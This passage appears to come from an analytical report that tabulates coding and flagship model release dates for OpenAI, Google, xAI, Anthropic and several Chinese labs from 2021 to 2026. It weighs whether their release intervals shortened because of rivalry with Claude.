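There were five more releases in 2023 than in 2022, mostly because more developers were releasing models. Three of the five came from developers new to the list: ServiceNow with Hugging Face, Meta, and DeepSeek. OpenAI and Salesforce each added one. If GPT-4 counts as a coding release, ChatGPT arguably should too, since it brought a new OpenAI model to the public in November 2022 and people used it to write code. OpenAI would then have two releases in each year.

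OpenAI's release intervals show no trend. It took 217 days to go from Codex to code-davinci-002, then 364 days to GPT-4 and another 237 to GPT-4 Turbo. Under the strict definition, OpenAI has only one interval, followed by 656 days without a new coding model up to the end of 2023. Salesforce did speed up, from an interval of about 14 months to one of five to ten weeks, but two intervals from one lab are weak evidence. The other three developers made one release each, so they have no intervals to compare.

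Most of the newcomers were also well behind the frontier. Salesforce's table uses HumanEval, a set of short Python problems that Chen and colleagues introduced with Codex. On the first attempt, the 2021 Codex model solved 28.8% of them, CodeGen2.5 solved 28.4% and the base version of StarCoder solved 30.1%. So in mid-2023 these developers were matching a two-year-old model. Code Llama solved 53.7%, which Meta described as on par with ChatGPT. Epoch AI ranks DeepSeek Coder 23rd of the 30 models it tracked at the time of its release. A count limited to frontier models would include OpenAI's releases but leave out nearly everything that made 2023 look fast.

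The 2023 figures therefore weaken one simple version of the claim, that coding releases were infrequent until Claude pulled ahead, but they don't show that the leading labs had already sped up.

### Google's code red

The best-known case of a lab hurrying in response to a rival also comes from this period. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. About three weeks later, the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", which 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT* likens to calling all hands on deck. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) says Google feared that people would ask a chatbot instead of using its search engine.

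Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reassigned teams to develop and release AI products before a conference planned for May. ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search* reports that he also brought the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, into several meetings, and quotes the *Times* on Google "upending existing plans". The Decoder cites a Bloomberg report that Google wanted to add generative AI within months to every service with more than a billion users, and a *Times* report that it planned more than 20 AI products that year. These four articles are weaker evidence than they seem, since they mostly repeat reports by the same two news organisations.

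If the reports are right, one popular product was enough to make a much larger company change its plans within weeks. That makes it more believable that a Claude model could do the same to OpenAI or Google. But it also shows that the labs could put this kind of pressure on each other without Anthropic, a year and a half before Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) recounts how pressure from Google led OpenAI to declare its own code red three years later.

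The episode is weaker evidence of racing in the strict sense, because Google could have moved staff and brought launches forward without shortening its tests. The reported push targeted search and consumer products, and AlphaCode 2 was still unreleased a year later, so a list of coding releases can miss even a large effort to move faster.

### Whether 2021 to 2023 is a fair baseline

The pace before 2024 may be a poor baseline because hardly anyone was selling coding models then. Labs had little reason to release them often, so almost any later pace would look fast by comparison.

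Demand for AI coding tools did exist before 2024. Silicon Republic's *GitHub’s code-writing AI is now available for all developers* (2022) reports that more than 1.2 million developers used Copilot during its preview, and OpenAI (2022) counted 70 applications running on Codex in May 2022. GitHub (2023) reported that Copilot wrote 27% of its users' code in June 2022 and 46% in February 2023. These are the company's own figures for people who had chosen the tool, but they suggest that those people kept using it.

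Early coding products made little money. OpenAI didn't charge for Codex during its beta, and Copilot cost $10 a month. If all 1.2 million preview users had paid, Copilot would have earned $144 million a year, less than half a percent of the $34 billion that Menlo Ventures estimates American enterprises spent on AI coding tools in 2026. The objection is mostly right for 2021 and 2022, and we can learn little about rivalry by comparing that period's 194-day interval with any figure from 2026.

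March 2023 is a useful start for the baseline because Copilot was already on sale, ChatGPT had proved that people wanted these models, and OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release new ones. The interval between releases pooled across developers is still a poor measure because so many of that year's releases came from newcomers behind the frontier. The most reliable comparison is between OpenAI's releases in 2023 and its own later ones. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo 237 days after GPT-4. Counting the updated GPT-4 of 13 June 2023 as a point release splits that interval into 91 and 146 days.

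Segreto puts OpenAI's mean interval between releases at 103 days in 2024 and 35 days in 2026. The two 2023 intervals average 119 days, and even the shorter one is more than twice the 2026 mean. OpenAI therefore probably did speed up, but it had hardly done so by 2024. This comparison rests on one 2023 interval, or two with the June update, and Segreto may use different rules for what counts as a release. It also uses general flagship models, because OpenAI had no separate coding model between March 2023 and 2025.

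Part of the objection still applies here, because the market for coding tools kept growing after 2023. This growth is no reason to doubt that OpenAI sped up, but OpenAI may have done so because each release had become worth far more money, rather than because of rivalry with Anthropic.

The ten releases contain no completed interval for Google, xAI or DeepSeek, so they give no baseline for those labs at all.

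## Coding releases by OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic since 2024

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released models more often in 2026 than in 2024, and xAI released them more often in 2026 than in 2025. The time between releases fell most at Anthropic, starting in early 2025. At OpenAI it fell in 2025 and again that winter. Google and xAI released models most often from the summer of 2026.

| Mean days between main releases | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
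|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 132 | 74 | 57 |
| Google | 91 | 34 | 37 |
| xAI | – | 114 | 61 |
| Anthropic | 112 | 80 | 32 |

Each figure is the mean of the intervals that ended in that year. Main releases are general flagship models, plus Google's Flash and Anthropic's Sonnet models, which were often the better choice for coding. They exclude smaller models such as GPT-5 mini, Gemini Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku. Models released on the same day count as one release.

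Coding-focused releases alone would be too few to show a trend, since OpenAI had none in 2024. The tables below therefore show how prominently each developer mentioned coding when describing a model. "Only" means the model was made for coding, "first" means coding led the list of uses, and "listed" means it came further down. A dash means the description doesn't mention coding, or the source for the release date has no description. Models marked "only" or "first" come closest to the definition of a coding-focused release.

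### OpenAI

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *Changelog*, which records when each model became available to outside developers through the company's programming interface (API), and from endoflife.date, which tracks software release and retirement dates.

| First public use | Model | Coding | Days since last flagship | Days since last in coding series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | – | 189 | |
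| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | – | 122 | |
| 5 December 2024 | o1 | – | 84 | |
| 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | – | 84 | |
| 14 April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | Listed | | |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | Listed | 48 | |
| 16 May 2025 | codex-1 | Only | | start |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | – | 113 | |
| 15 September 2025 | GPT-5-Codex | Only | | 122 |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Listed | 97 | |
| 13 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex | Only | | |
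| 19 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Only | | 65 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Listed | 29 | |
| 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Only | | 29 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Only | 56 | 49 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | – | 28 | 28 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | – | 49 | 49 |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | – | 77 | 77 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Listed | 56 | 56 |
| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | – | | |
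| 29 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | First | | |
| 26 October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra | – | | |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | First | 75 | 75 |

The last column follows OpenAI's leading coding model from codex-1, which powered its 2025 coding agent, to GPT-6.2. The first two intervals between releases average 94 days, the four that ended between December 2025 and April 2026 average 39, and the three since then average 69. OpenAI's releases in this series were therefore most frequent around the turn of 2026. By November 2026, the average gap was almost 80% longer than at that peak, though still shorter than in 2025.

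The dates are mostly accurate, but they mix product launches with API releases. OpenAI put its early Codex models into its own products first and opened them to outside developers later. The delay was 8 days for GPT-5-Codex, 15 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 27 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 19 for GPT-5.3-Codex. From GPT-5.4 onward, it was at most a day. OpenAI never released codex-1 through the API, but offered developers a smaller version called codex-mini-latest.

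Using API release dates throughout, and codex-mini-latest in place of codex-1, gives intervals of 131, 72, 41, 41, 9, 50, 76, 56 and 75 days. Releases still came fastest in early 2026. The 9-day interval arose because GPT-5.3-Codex reached the API late, so it is weak evidence of how fast OpenAI was developing models.

GPT-6 Astra's release date is also slightly uncertain. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Astra for Coding and Computer Use* (2026), OpenAI first gave the model to a limited set of organisations while rolling it out to paying ChatGPT users. A few days' difference would not affect the trend.

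A more serious problem is that the rule for including models changes partway through the series. The series leaves out general models in 2025, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but includes them from GPT-5.4 onward. This change is reasonable because OpenAI stopped making separate Codex models after February 2026 and programmers moved to the general ones. endoflife.date lists GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5.2-Codex, and GPT-6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5.3-Codex. Even so, the first interval of 122 days looks long partly because the series omits GPT-5, which came out in the middle of it.

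A consistent counting rule could be broad or narrow. If general models count throughout, OpenAI made five releases in the 36 days from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2-Codex, which makes the peak at the end of 2025 sharper. If only models marked "only" or "first" count, OpenAI went 236 days without a coding-focused release, from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6.1 Sol. That gap is misleading because OpenAI was selling better coding models under general names the whole time.

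#### Adding GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol

Adding the two Sol models of September 2026 changes the result more than any of these choices. It splits the last interval of 75 days into intervals of 19, 7 and 49 days. OpenAI presented GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as intelligent as Astra for coding, computer use and professional work, at a fifth of the price.

| Coding series | Intervals | Mean | Median | Mean of the last three |
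|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the two Sol models | 9 | 61 days | 56 days | 69 days |
| With them | 11 | 50 days | 49 days | 25 days |

Including the Sol models moves OpenAI's fastest stretch of releases from the winter to September 2026. Whether OpenAI appears to have slowed down or to be still accelerating therefore depends on whether those models are counted.

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol seem better left out of a count of frontier releases, because both were cheaper companions to Astra and GPT-6 Sol came out less than three weeks after it. If OpenAI had released the GPT-6 models on a single day, as it did with GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Sol would have added no interval. The case for counting GPT-6.1 Sol is stronger, since OpenAI named coding first among its uses. Adding it alone splits the 75-day interval into 26 and 49 days.

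Most of these disputes don't affect the flagship series, which also reaches back to 2024. The mean interval between releases in this series fell by 44% between 2024 and 2025 and by another 23% in 2026. The 2024 mean is based on three intervals. The longest runs from the preview of GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 to GPT-4o. OpenAI released a finished version of GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, and counting it as a new model would lower the 2024 mean from 132 days to 99, close to Segreto's 103.

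The second fall in OpenAI's flagship release intervals began in December 2025, with GPT-5.2. The four intervals up to GPT-5.1 average 86 days, and the seven since then average 53. By summer, releases had slowed again, but not to their earlier pace.

### Google

The dates for Google's releases up to August 2026 come from Epoch AI's table, which doesn't describe the models. The dates for October and November come from TecAdmin (2026), a technical blog that compiled vendors' announcements. Gemini 3.8 Flash came out between these two sets of releases and was covered by iClarified in *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* (2026).

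| First public use | Model | Coding | Days since last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 153 |
| 23 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 9 |
| 24 September 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, updated | – | 124 |
| 11 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | 78 |
| 21 January 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | – | 41 |
| 5 February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Pro and Flash | – | 15 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 54 |
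| 17 April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 17 |
| 6 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, updated | First | 19 |
| 20 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, updated | – | 14 |
| 5 June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, updated | – | 16 |
| 17 June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, updated | – | 12 |
| 25 September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, updated | – | 100 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Listed | 54 |
| 17 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash | – | 29 |
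| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 64 |
| 19 May 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | – | 89 |
| 21 July 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | – | 63 |
| 13 August 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 23 |
| 2 September 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 20 |
| 13 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | – | 41 |
| 10 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | First | 28 |
| 12 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | First | 2 |
| 18 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | First | 6 |

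Google's mean interval between releases fell by more than half between 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's table omits Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google released in February 2024. Adding it would lower the 2024 mean from 91 days to 73, which is still more than twice the 2025 mean.

The interval fell again in 2026 only if updates that kept the same version number are not counted as releases. In 2025 Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro twice and Gemini 2.5 Flash three times without changing their version numbers. In 2026 it gave each new Flash model its own number, from 3.5 in May to 3.8 in September. The mean interval rose slightly, from 34 days to 37, if every dated version counts, but halved, from 74 days to 37, if only new names and numbers count. Counting every dated version is fairer, because the names changed more than the pace of releases did.

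Google's releases also sped up within 2026, which the yearly means don't show. Its first three intervals that year averaged 72 days, and the six since July have averaged 20. Part of that drop comes from Google releasing the four Gemini 4 models over five weeks. TecAdmin describes Carbon as the most capable of them, Neon as nearly as good but faster, Argon as a more economical frontier model and Hydrogen as the successor to Flash. If the four count as one release on 13 October, the three intervals from August to October average 28 days, which is a smaller speedup but still a clear one.

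Google's Pro line shows no such acceleration. Its releases were closest together in spring 2025, when Google released three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro at intervals of 36 and 30 days. Gemini 3 Pro followed 166 days later, Gemini 3.1 Pro 93 days after that, and Gemini 4 Argon after another 236 days.

Google has also made coding much more prominent. The clearest early case is the Gemini 2.5 Pro update of 6 May 2025, which Google promoted mainly for coding and building interactive web apps. By November 2026, Google put coding first in almost everything it wrote about its new models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe Carbon as a model for "complex, real-world tasks across coding, finance, legal, cybersecurity, and science", Hydrogen as a model for everyday coding and agents, and Neon as offering "high-performance coding". Because every flagship is now a coding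 model, the label "coding model" no longer helps identify the releases that matter here.

The table counts public previews, so it includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google Cloud still listed under a preview name in mid-November 2026, nine months after customers began using it. The late-October preview of Gemini 4 Carbon doesn't count because Google gave it only to a group of cybersecurity defenders. The public got access on 10 November.

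### xAI

xAI's documentation now uses the name SpaceXSI. The company's own log, SpaceXSI's *Release Notes*, begins in November 2024 and omits some models, so three of the dates below come from Epoch AI's table.

| First public use | Model | Coding | Days since last flagship | Days since last coding-focused release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2024 | Grok 2, updated | – | start | |
| 19 February 2025 | Grok 3 beta | – | 69 | |
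| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 | – | 140 | |
| 28 August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | Only | | start |
| 19 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 133 | |
| 17 February 2026 | Grok 4.20 | – | 90 | |
| 17 April 2026 | Grok 4.3 beta | – | 59 | |
| 19 May 2026 | Grok Build 0.1 | Only | | 264 |
| 8 July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | First | 82 | 50 |
| 12 August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | First | 35 | 35 |
| 21 September 2026 | Grok 4.7 | First | 40 | 40 |

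The mean flagship interval fell by 46%, from 114 days in 2025 to 61 in 2026. This result depends partly on counting Grok 4.1 Fast, which Epoch AI's table omits. Without it, the flagship series has a 223-day gap between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, and the 2026 mean rises to 88 days. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast during that gap, but neither was a new flagship. Grok 4.1 Fast was also a faster and cheaper model, so a strict count might exclude it, but its new version number shows that xAI had moved on from Grok 4 by then.

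xAI's release dates are less certain than OpenAI's. For Grok 3, an unofficial copy of xAI's news page dates the beta to 19 February 2025, SpaceXSI's log dates the API release to 3 April, and Epoch AI's table lists 9 April. Epoch AI dates Grok 4.20 to 17 February 2026, three weeks before it appeared in the log. Neither difference changes the direction of the trend, because the shortest intervals between releases are in the summer of 2026, when the log and Epoch AI's table agree on all the dates they share.

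xAI entered the market for coding agents late. In May 2026 it released Grok Build, which Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026) described as the company's first coding agent. The model made for it, Grok Build 0.1, followed five days later in early access. If that was too limited to count as public, xAI went 314 days between coding-focused releases, from Grok Code Fast 1 to Grok 4.5.

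xAI then merged its coding and general models, much as OpenAI had done a few months earlier. When Grok 4.5 came out, the company replaced references to both Grok 4.3 and Grok Build 0.1 in its documentation, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs release notes (July 2025)* (2026). The log introduces Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 in almost the same words, as models for "coding, agentic tasks, and knowledge work".

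xAI's coding releases went from one interval of 264 days to three of 50, 35 and 40 days. xAI had barely competed in coding before May 2026, which mostly explains the long interval. Its releases may also have slowed again. SpaceXSI's log showed no new language model between 21 September and its last update on 13 November, a gap of at least 53 days that is longer than any of the previous three. The 2026 mean excludes this unfinished interval.

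### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Release notes* begin in August 2025, so the earlier rows have no coding label. Missing labels matter less for Anthropic than for the other companies, because the claim is that rivals are reacting to Claude's coding lead.

| First public use | Model | Coding | Days since last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 | – | 104 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 108 |
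| 22 October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | – | 124 |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 125 |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | – | 87 |
| 5 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | – | 75 |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Listed | 55 |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 56 |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | First | 73 |
| 17 February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | First | 12 |
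| 16 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | First | 58 |
| 28 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | First | 42 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | – | 12 |
| 30 June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Listed | 21 |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | – | 24 |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | First | 39 |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 21 |
| 28 September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | – | 6 |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 42 |

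Epoch AI's table dates Claude 3 to 29 February 2024, four days before its public release. The date for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the date for Sonnet 5.5 from International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, and the date for Fable 5.2 from TecAdmin. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 three days after launch and restored it on 1 July, but launch day still counts as its first day of public use.

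Anthropic released coding models slowly in 2024. In June it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which began its coding lead, and then took four months to update it and another four to replace it. The interval between releases shortened steadily during 2025, and the mean fell by 60%, from 80 days in 2025 to 32 in 2026. Since the start of June 2026, the mean has been 24 days. Including Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.5 would lower the yearly means to 66 days for 2025 and 29 for 2026.

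Most of the recent change comes from Anthropic selling more kinds of model at once. Sonnet is the mid-priced line, Opus was the top line until June 2026, and Fable is now above it. Anthropic releases models much more often than it updates any one line.

| Line | Days between successive versions |
|---|---|
| Sonnet, June 2024 to September 2026 | 124, 125, 87, 130, 141, 133, 90 |
| Opus, May 2025 to September 2026 | 75, 111, 73, 70, 42, 57, 60 |
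| Fable, June to November 2026 | 84, 69 |

Anthropic has replaced its Sonnet model about every four months since mid-2024, with no clear acceleration until perhaps the latest version. The mean interval between Opus releases fell from 93 days in 2025 to 60 in 2026. The interval between releases across all three model lines fell much further because those releases are now staggered. Combining the model lines shortens the measured interval in the same way that combining companies does.

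OpenAI's September releases work the same way, with Astra as the top line and Sol as the cheaper one. The 24-day interval matters to a customer who always wants the newest Claude. The 60 days between Opus versions are better evidence of whether Anthropic has less time to finish each model, but they don't show how long it spent on any one model, since teams can work on several at once.

This record also limits what the pace of Anthropic's rivals can prove. Among the three companies with figures for 2024, Anthropic had the second longest mean interval between releases that year, and by 2026 it had the shortest. If OpenAI was responding to Claude in the winter of 2025, it was responding to a company that was also speeding up its releases. Influence could have run in either direction, and the intervals alone can't show which.

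### The cluster of October and November 2026

Releases clustered again in autumn 2026. TecAdmin calls November one of the busiest months yet for frontier models because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships within ten days.

| Date | Release | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Google |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI |
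| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google |
| 12 November | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | OpenAI |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | Google |

The Hindi newspaper *Amar Ujala* counted 44 models from these three companies and Meta between the start of 2026 and 18 November, including 12 since 7 October. Those 12 averaged one every 3.6 days, compared with one every 8.7 days earlier in the year. The 7 October to 18 November period begins and ends on release days, which makes it look busier than one chosen at random. The newspaper also counted models released together as separate, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol.

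September was at least as busy, with eight releases in 30 days. In the first three days, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Grok 4.7, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed between 21 and 29 September. The table above also lists eight releases, but over 43 days, and two of them are smaller models that the main series leave out. In the 40 days between GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2, the only release in the main series was Gemini 4 Argon.

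OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic all released new models within 13 days in November 2025. They did so again within 15 days in February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day. Releases can cluster like this without any company releasing models more often, if their schedules happen to line up or they choose to launch together.

Of the four companies, only Google was releasing much faster than usual in November 2026, and it was spreading one family of models over several dates. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 came 42 days after its previous main release, longer than its average gap for the year. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 came 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, also longer than the company's average. xAI had not released a new language model since September.

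TecAdmin writes that OpenAI "answered" the other two companies with GPT-6.2. The model came out eight days after Fable 5.2, so OpenAI may have chosen the launch date in response, but it must have trained the model before Fable 5.2 came out. The companies were also competing on price. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both launched at $8 per million tokens (pieces of text) of input and $40 per million of output, each 20% less than the previous model.

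The heads of all four companies endorsed a slower pace of AI progress in September, but International Business Times remarked that the first week of October "did not look like a pause". Launches in October and November are weak evidence about that commitment, since the companies could have finished training the models before making it.

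## Coding releases by Chinese labs

Chinese labs released a great many coding models in 2026, but there is much less evidence that any one of them sped up than for the American labs. DeepSeek, the only one with a dated series going back to 2024, waited longer on average between releases in 2026 than in 2024. Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models) may have sped up slightly.

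| Mean days between main releases | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 37 | 49 | 53 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | – | 74 | 60 or 75 |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | – | 98 to 128 | 88 |
| Zhipu (GLM) | – | 71 | at most 70 |

Each figure is again the mean of the intervals that ended in that year. Moonshot's 2025 figure comes from a single interval, and Alibaba's 2026 figure depends on whether a small but capable model counts.

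### The dated releases

The DeepSeek dates come from the company's *Change Log*, which records API changes. The coding labels mean the same as in the tables for the American labs.

| First public use | Model | Coding | Days since last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2, updated | – | start |
| 14 June 2024 | Coder-V2 | Only | 28 |
| 28 June 2024 | V2, updated | Listed | 14 |
| 24 July 2024 | Coder-V2, updated | Only | 26 |
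| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | Listed | 43 |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5, updated | Listed | 96 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | – | 16 |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | – | 25 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3, updated | Listed | 63 |
| 28 May 2025 | R1, updated | Listed | 65 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | Listed | 85 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Listed | 32 |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | – | 7 |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | – | 63 |
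| 24 April 2026 | V4 preview | – | 144 |
| 31 July 2026 | V4-Flash | Listed | 98 |
| 13 August 2026 | V4-Pro | Listed | 13 |
| 21 August 2026 | V4-Flash-Vision-Exp | Listed | 8 |
| 10 September 2026 | V4.1-Flash | Listed | 20 |
| 17 October 2026 | V4.1-Flash, updated | Listed | 37 |

DeepSeek had made a separate coding model since 2023 but merged it with its chat model in September 2024. Its only strictly coding-focused releases from 2024 to 2026 are therefore the two Coder-V2 releases, which came 40 days apart. OpenAI made the same change about a year and a half after DeepSeek.

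DeepSeek had a burst of releases in the summer of 2026, after two of its longest waits, which the yearly means don't show. Its median interval between releases rose from 27 days in 2024 to 63 in 2025, then fell to 29 in 2026. By both mean and median, DeepSeek was no faster in 2026 than in 2024. The first release in the burst, the V4-Flash of 31 July, was also a modest step, since it had the same architecture and size as the April preview and DeepSeek had only repeated the post-training.

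For the other labs, the 2025 dates come mostly from Epoch AI and the 2026 dates mostly from Willison, who tries out new models on his blog.

| Lab | First public use | Model | Coding | Days since lab's last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 29 April 2025 | Qwen3 | – | start |
| Alibaba | 25 July 2025 | Qwen3 Thinking | – | 87 |
| Alibaba | 24 September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | – | 61 |
| Alibaba | January 2026 | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | – | 99 to 129 |
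| Alibaba | 16 February 2026 | Qwen 3.5 | Listed | 16 to 46 |
| Alibaba | 22 April 2026 | Qwen 3.6 27B | First | 65 |
| Alibaba | May 2026 | Qwen 3.7 Max | – | 9 to 39 |
| Alibaba | 20 July 2026 | Qwen 3.8 Max | Listed | 50 to 80 |
| Moonshot | July 2025 | Kimi K2 | – | start |
| Moonshot | 6 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | – | 98 to 128 |
| Moonshot | 26 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | First | 81 |
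| Moonshot | April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | – | about 85 |
| Moonshot | 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | – | about 85 |
| Moonshot | 23 October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | 99 |
| Zhipu | 3 August 2025 | GLM-4.5 | – | start |
| Zhipu | 30 September 2025 | GLM-4.6 | – | 58 |
| Zhipu | 22 December 2025 | GLM-4.7 | First | 83 |
| Zhipu | 11 February 2026 | GLM-5 | First | 51 |
| Zhipu | 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | – | 55 |
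| Zhipu | 13 June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | – | 67 |
| Zhipu | By 29 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | – | at most 108 |
| MiniMax | 11 February 2026 | M2.5 | First | – |

The table has only one firmly dated release from MiniMax, a Shanghai lab, and none from the phone maker Xiaomi, so it gives no release interval for either. It also omits Alibaba's separate Qwen-Coder models, and including them would shorten Alibaba's intervals.

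Much of Alibaba's apparent speedup comes from a change in how it numbers its models. It took 293 days to go from Qwen3 to Qwen 3.5, then an average of 51 days for each of the next three versions, but Alibaba had released several models under the Qwen3 name in 2025, just as Google kept updating Gemini 2.5. The release date of Qwen 3.8 Max is also uncertain. Willison was already trying the model on 20 July, while Daily Sabah's *Alibaba unveils biggest AI model as DeepSeek sets new low-cost benchmark* reports that Alibaba introduced it on 3 August and had not yet released it.

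Moonshot is the steadiest of the group, with a new Kimi about every three months throughout 2026.

### The cluster before the Lunar New Year

In the three weeks before Lunar New Year, which fell on 17 February 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, Zhipu released GLM-5, MiniMax released M2.5, and Alibaba released Qwen 3.5. In the same period ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released Doubao-Seed-2.0, which included a dedicated coding model. Reuters dates the GLM-5 release to 11 February, while other outlets give 12 February.

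Observers at the time gave two explanations for the releases before Lunar New Year. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse* (2026) describes the holiday as a launch deadline, because a strong release just beforehand gets attention while people across the country are at home on social media. Bloomberg's report, carried by The Star as *ByteDance, Zhipu jolt China's AI model race ahead of New Year*, describes companies rushing out products to pre-empt DeepSeek, whose R1 had attracted a surge of users around the previous year's holiday. Recode China AI gives the same explanation in *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* (2026), and suspects that MiniMax timed its fairly minor update to coincide with the other launches.

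DeepSeek didn't release V4 until 24 April. The Decoder's *Chinese AI companies rush to ship new models before Lunar New Year* had already reported that training of DeepSeek's next big model was running late because of the model's size. If the Bloomberg account is right, several companies hurried because of a DeepSeek release that didn't come when expected, and a list of release dates can't show that kind of rivalry.

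A shared deadline can also make independent releases look like reactions. Two labs that both want to launch before the holiday may release within days of each other without knowing each other's plans, and the second will appear to be responding to the first.

Zhipu released GLM-5 six days after Claude Opus 4.6 came out, but had almost certainly finished the model before Opus 4.6 appeared. The reaction lag (the days between a Claude release and a rival's next release) would therefore make GLM-5 look like a very quick response. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026) reports that OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, put GLM-5 online anonymously as "Pony Alpha" on 6 February, one day after the Claude launch. Zhipu also compared GLM-5 with the older Opus 4.5 in its published scores.

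The cluster suggests a common cause, but the evidence isn't overwhelming. If five labs each release every 75 days on independent schedules, all five will release within some three-week span in about 3% of cycles. If any one of six labs can be missing, as DeepSeek was, the figure rises to as much as 14%.

Whatever brought the launches close together seems to have had little effect on each lab's pace. If a lab had rushed to meet a deadline, the interval before the launch should have been short and the one after it long. Zhipu's intervals were 51 and 55 days, and Moonshot's were 81 and about 85. Launches also clustered outside the holiday period. *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (Liu, 2026) reports releases by DeepSeek, MiniMax and ByteDance on a single Friday in July, although two of the three were for generating video.

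### Claude as the model to beat

There is good evidence that Chinese developers treated Claude as the standard for coding. Reuters reported that Zhipu described GLM-5 in a press release as approaching Claude Opus 4.5 on coding benchmarks. Zhipu reported that GLM-5 solved 77.8% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with 80.9% for Opus 4.5, 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and 75.4% for GPT-5.2.

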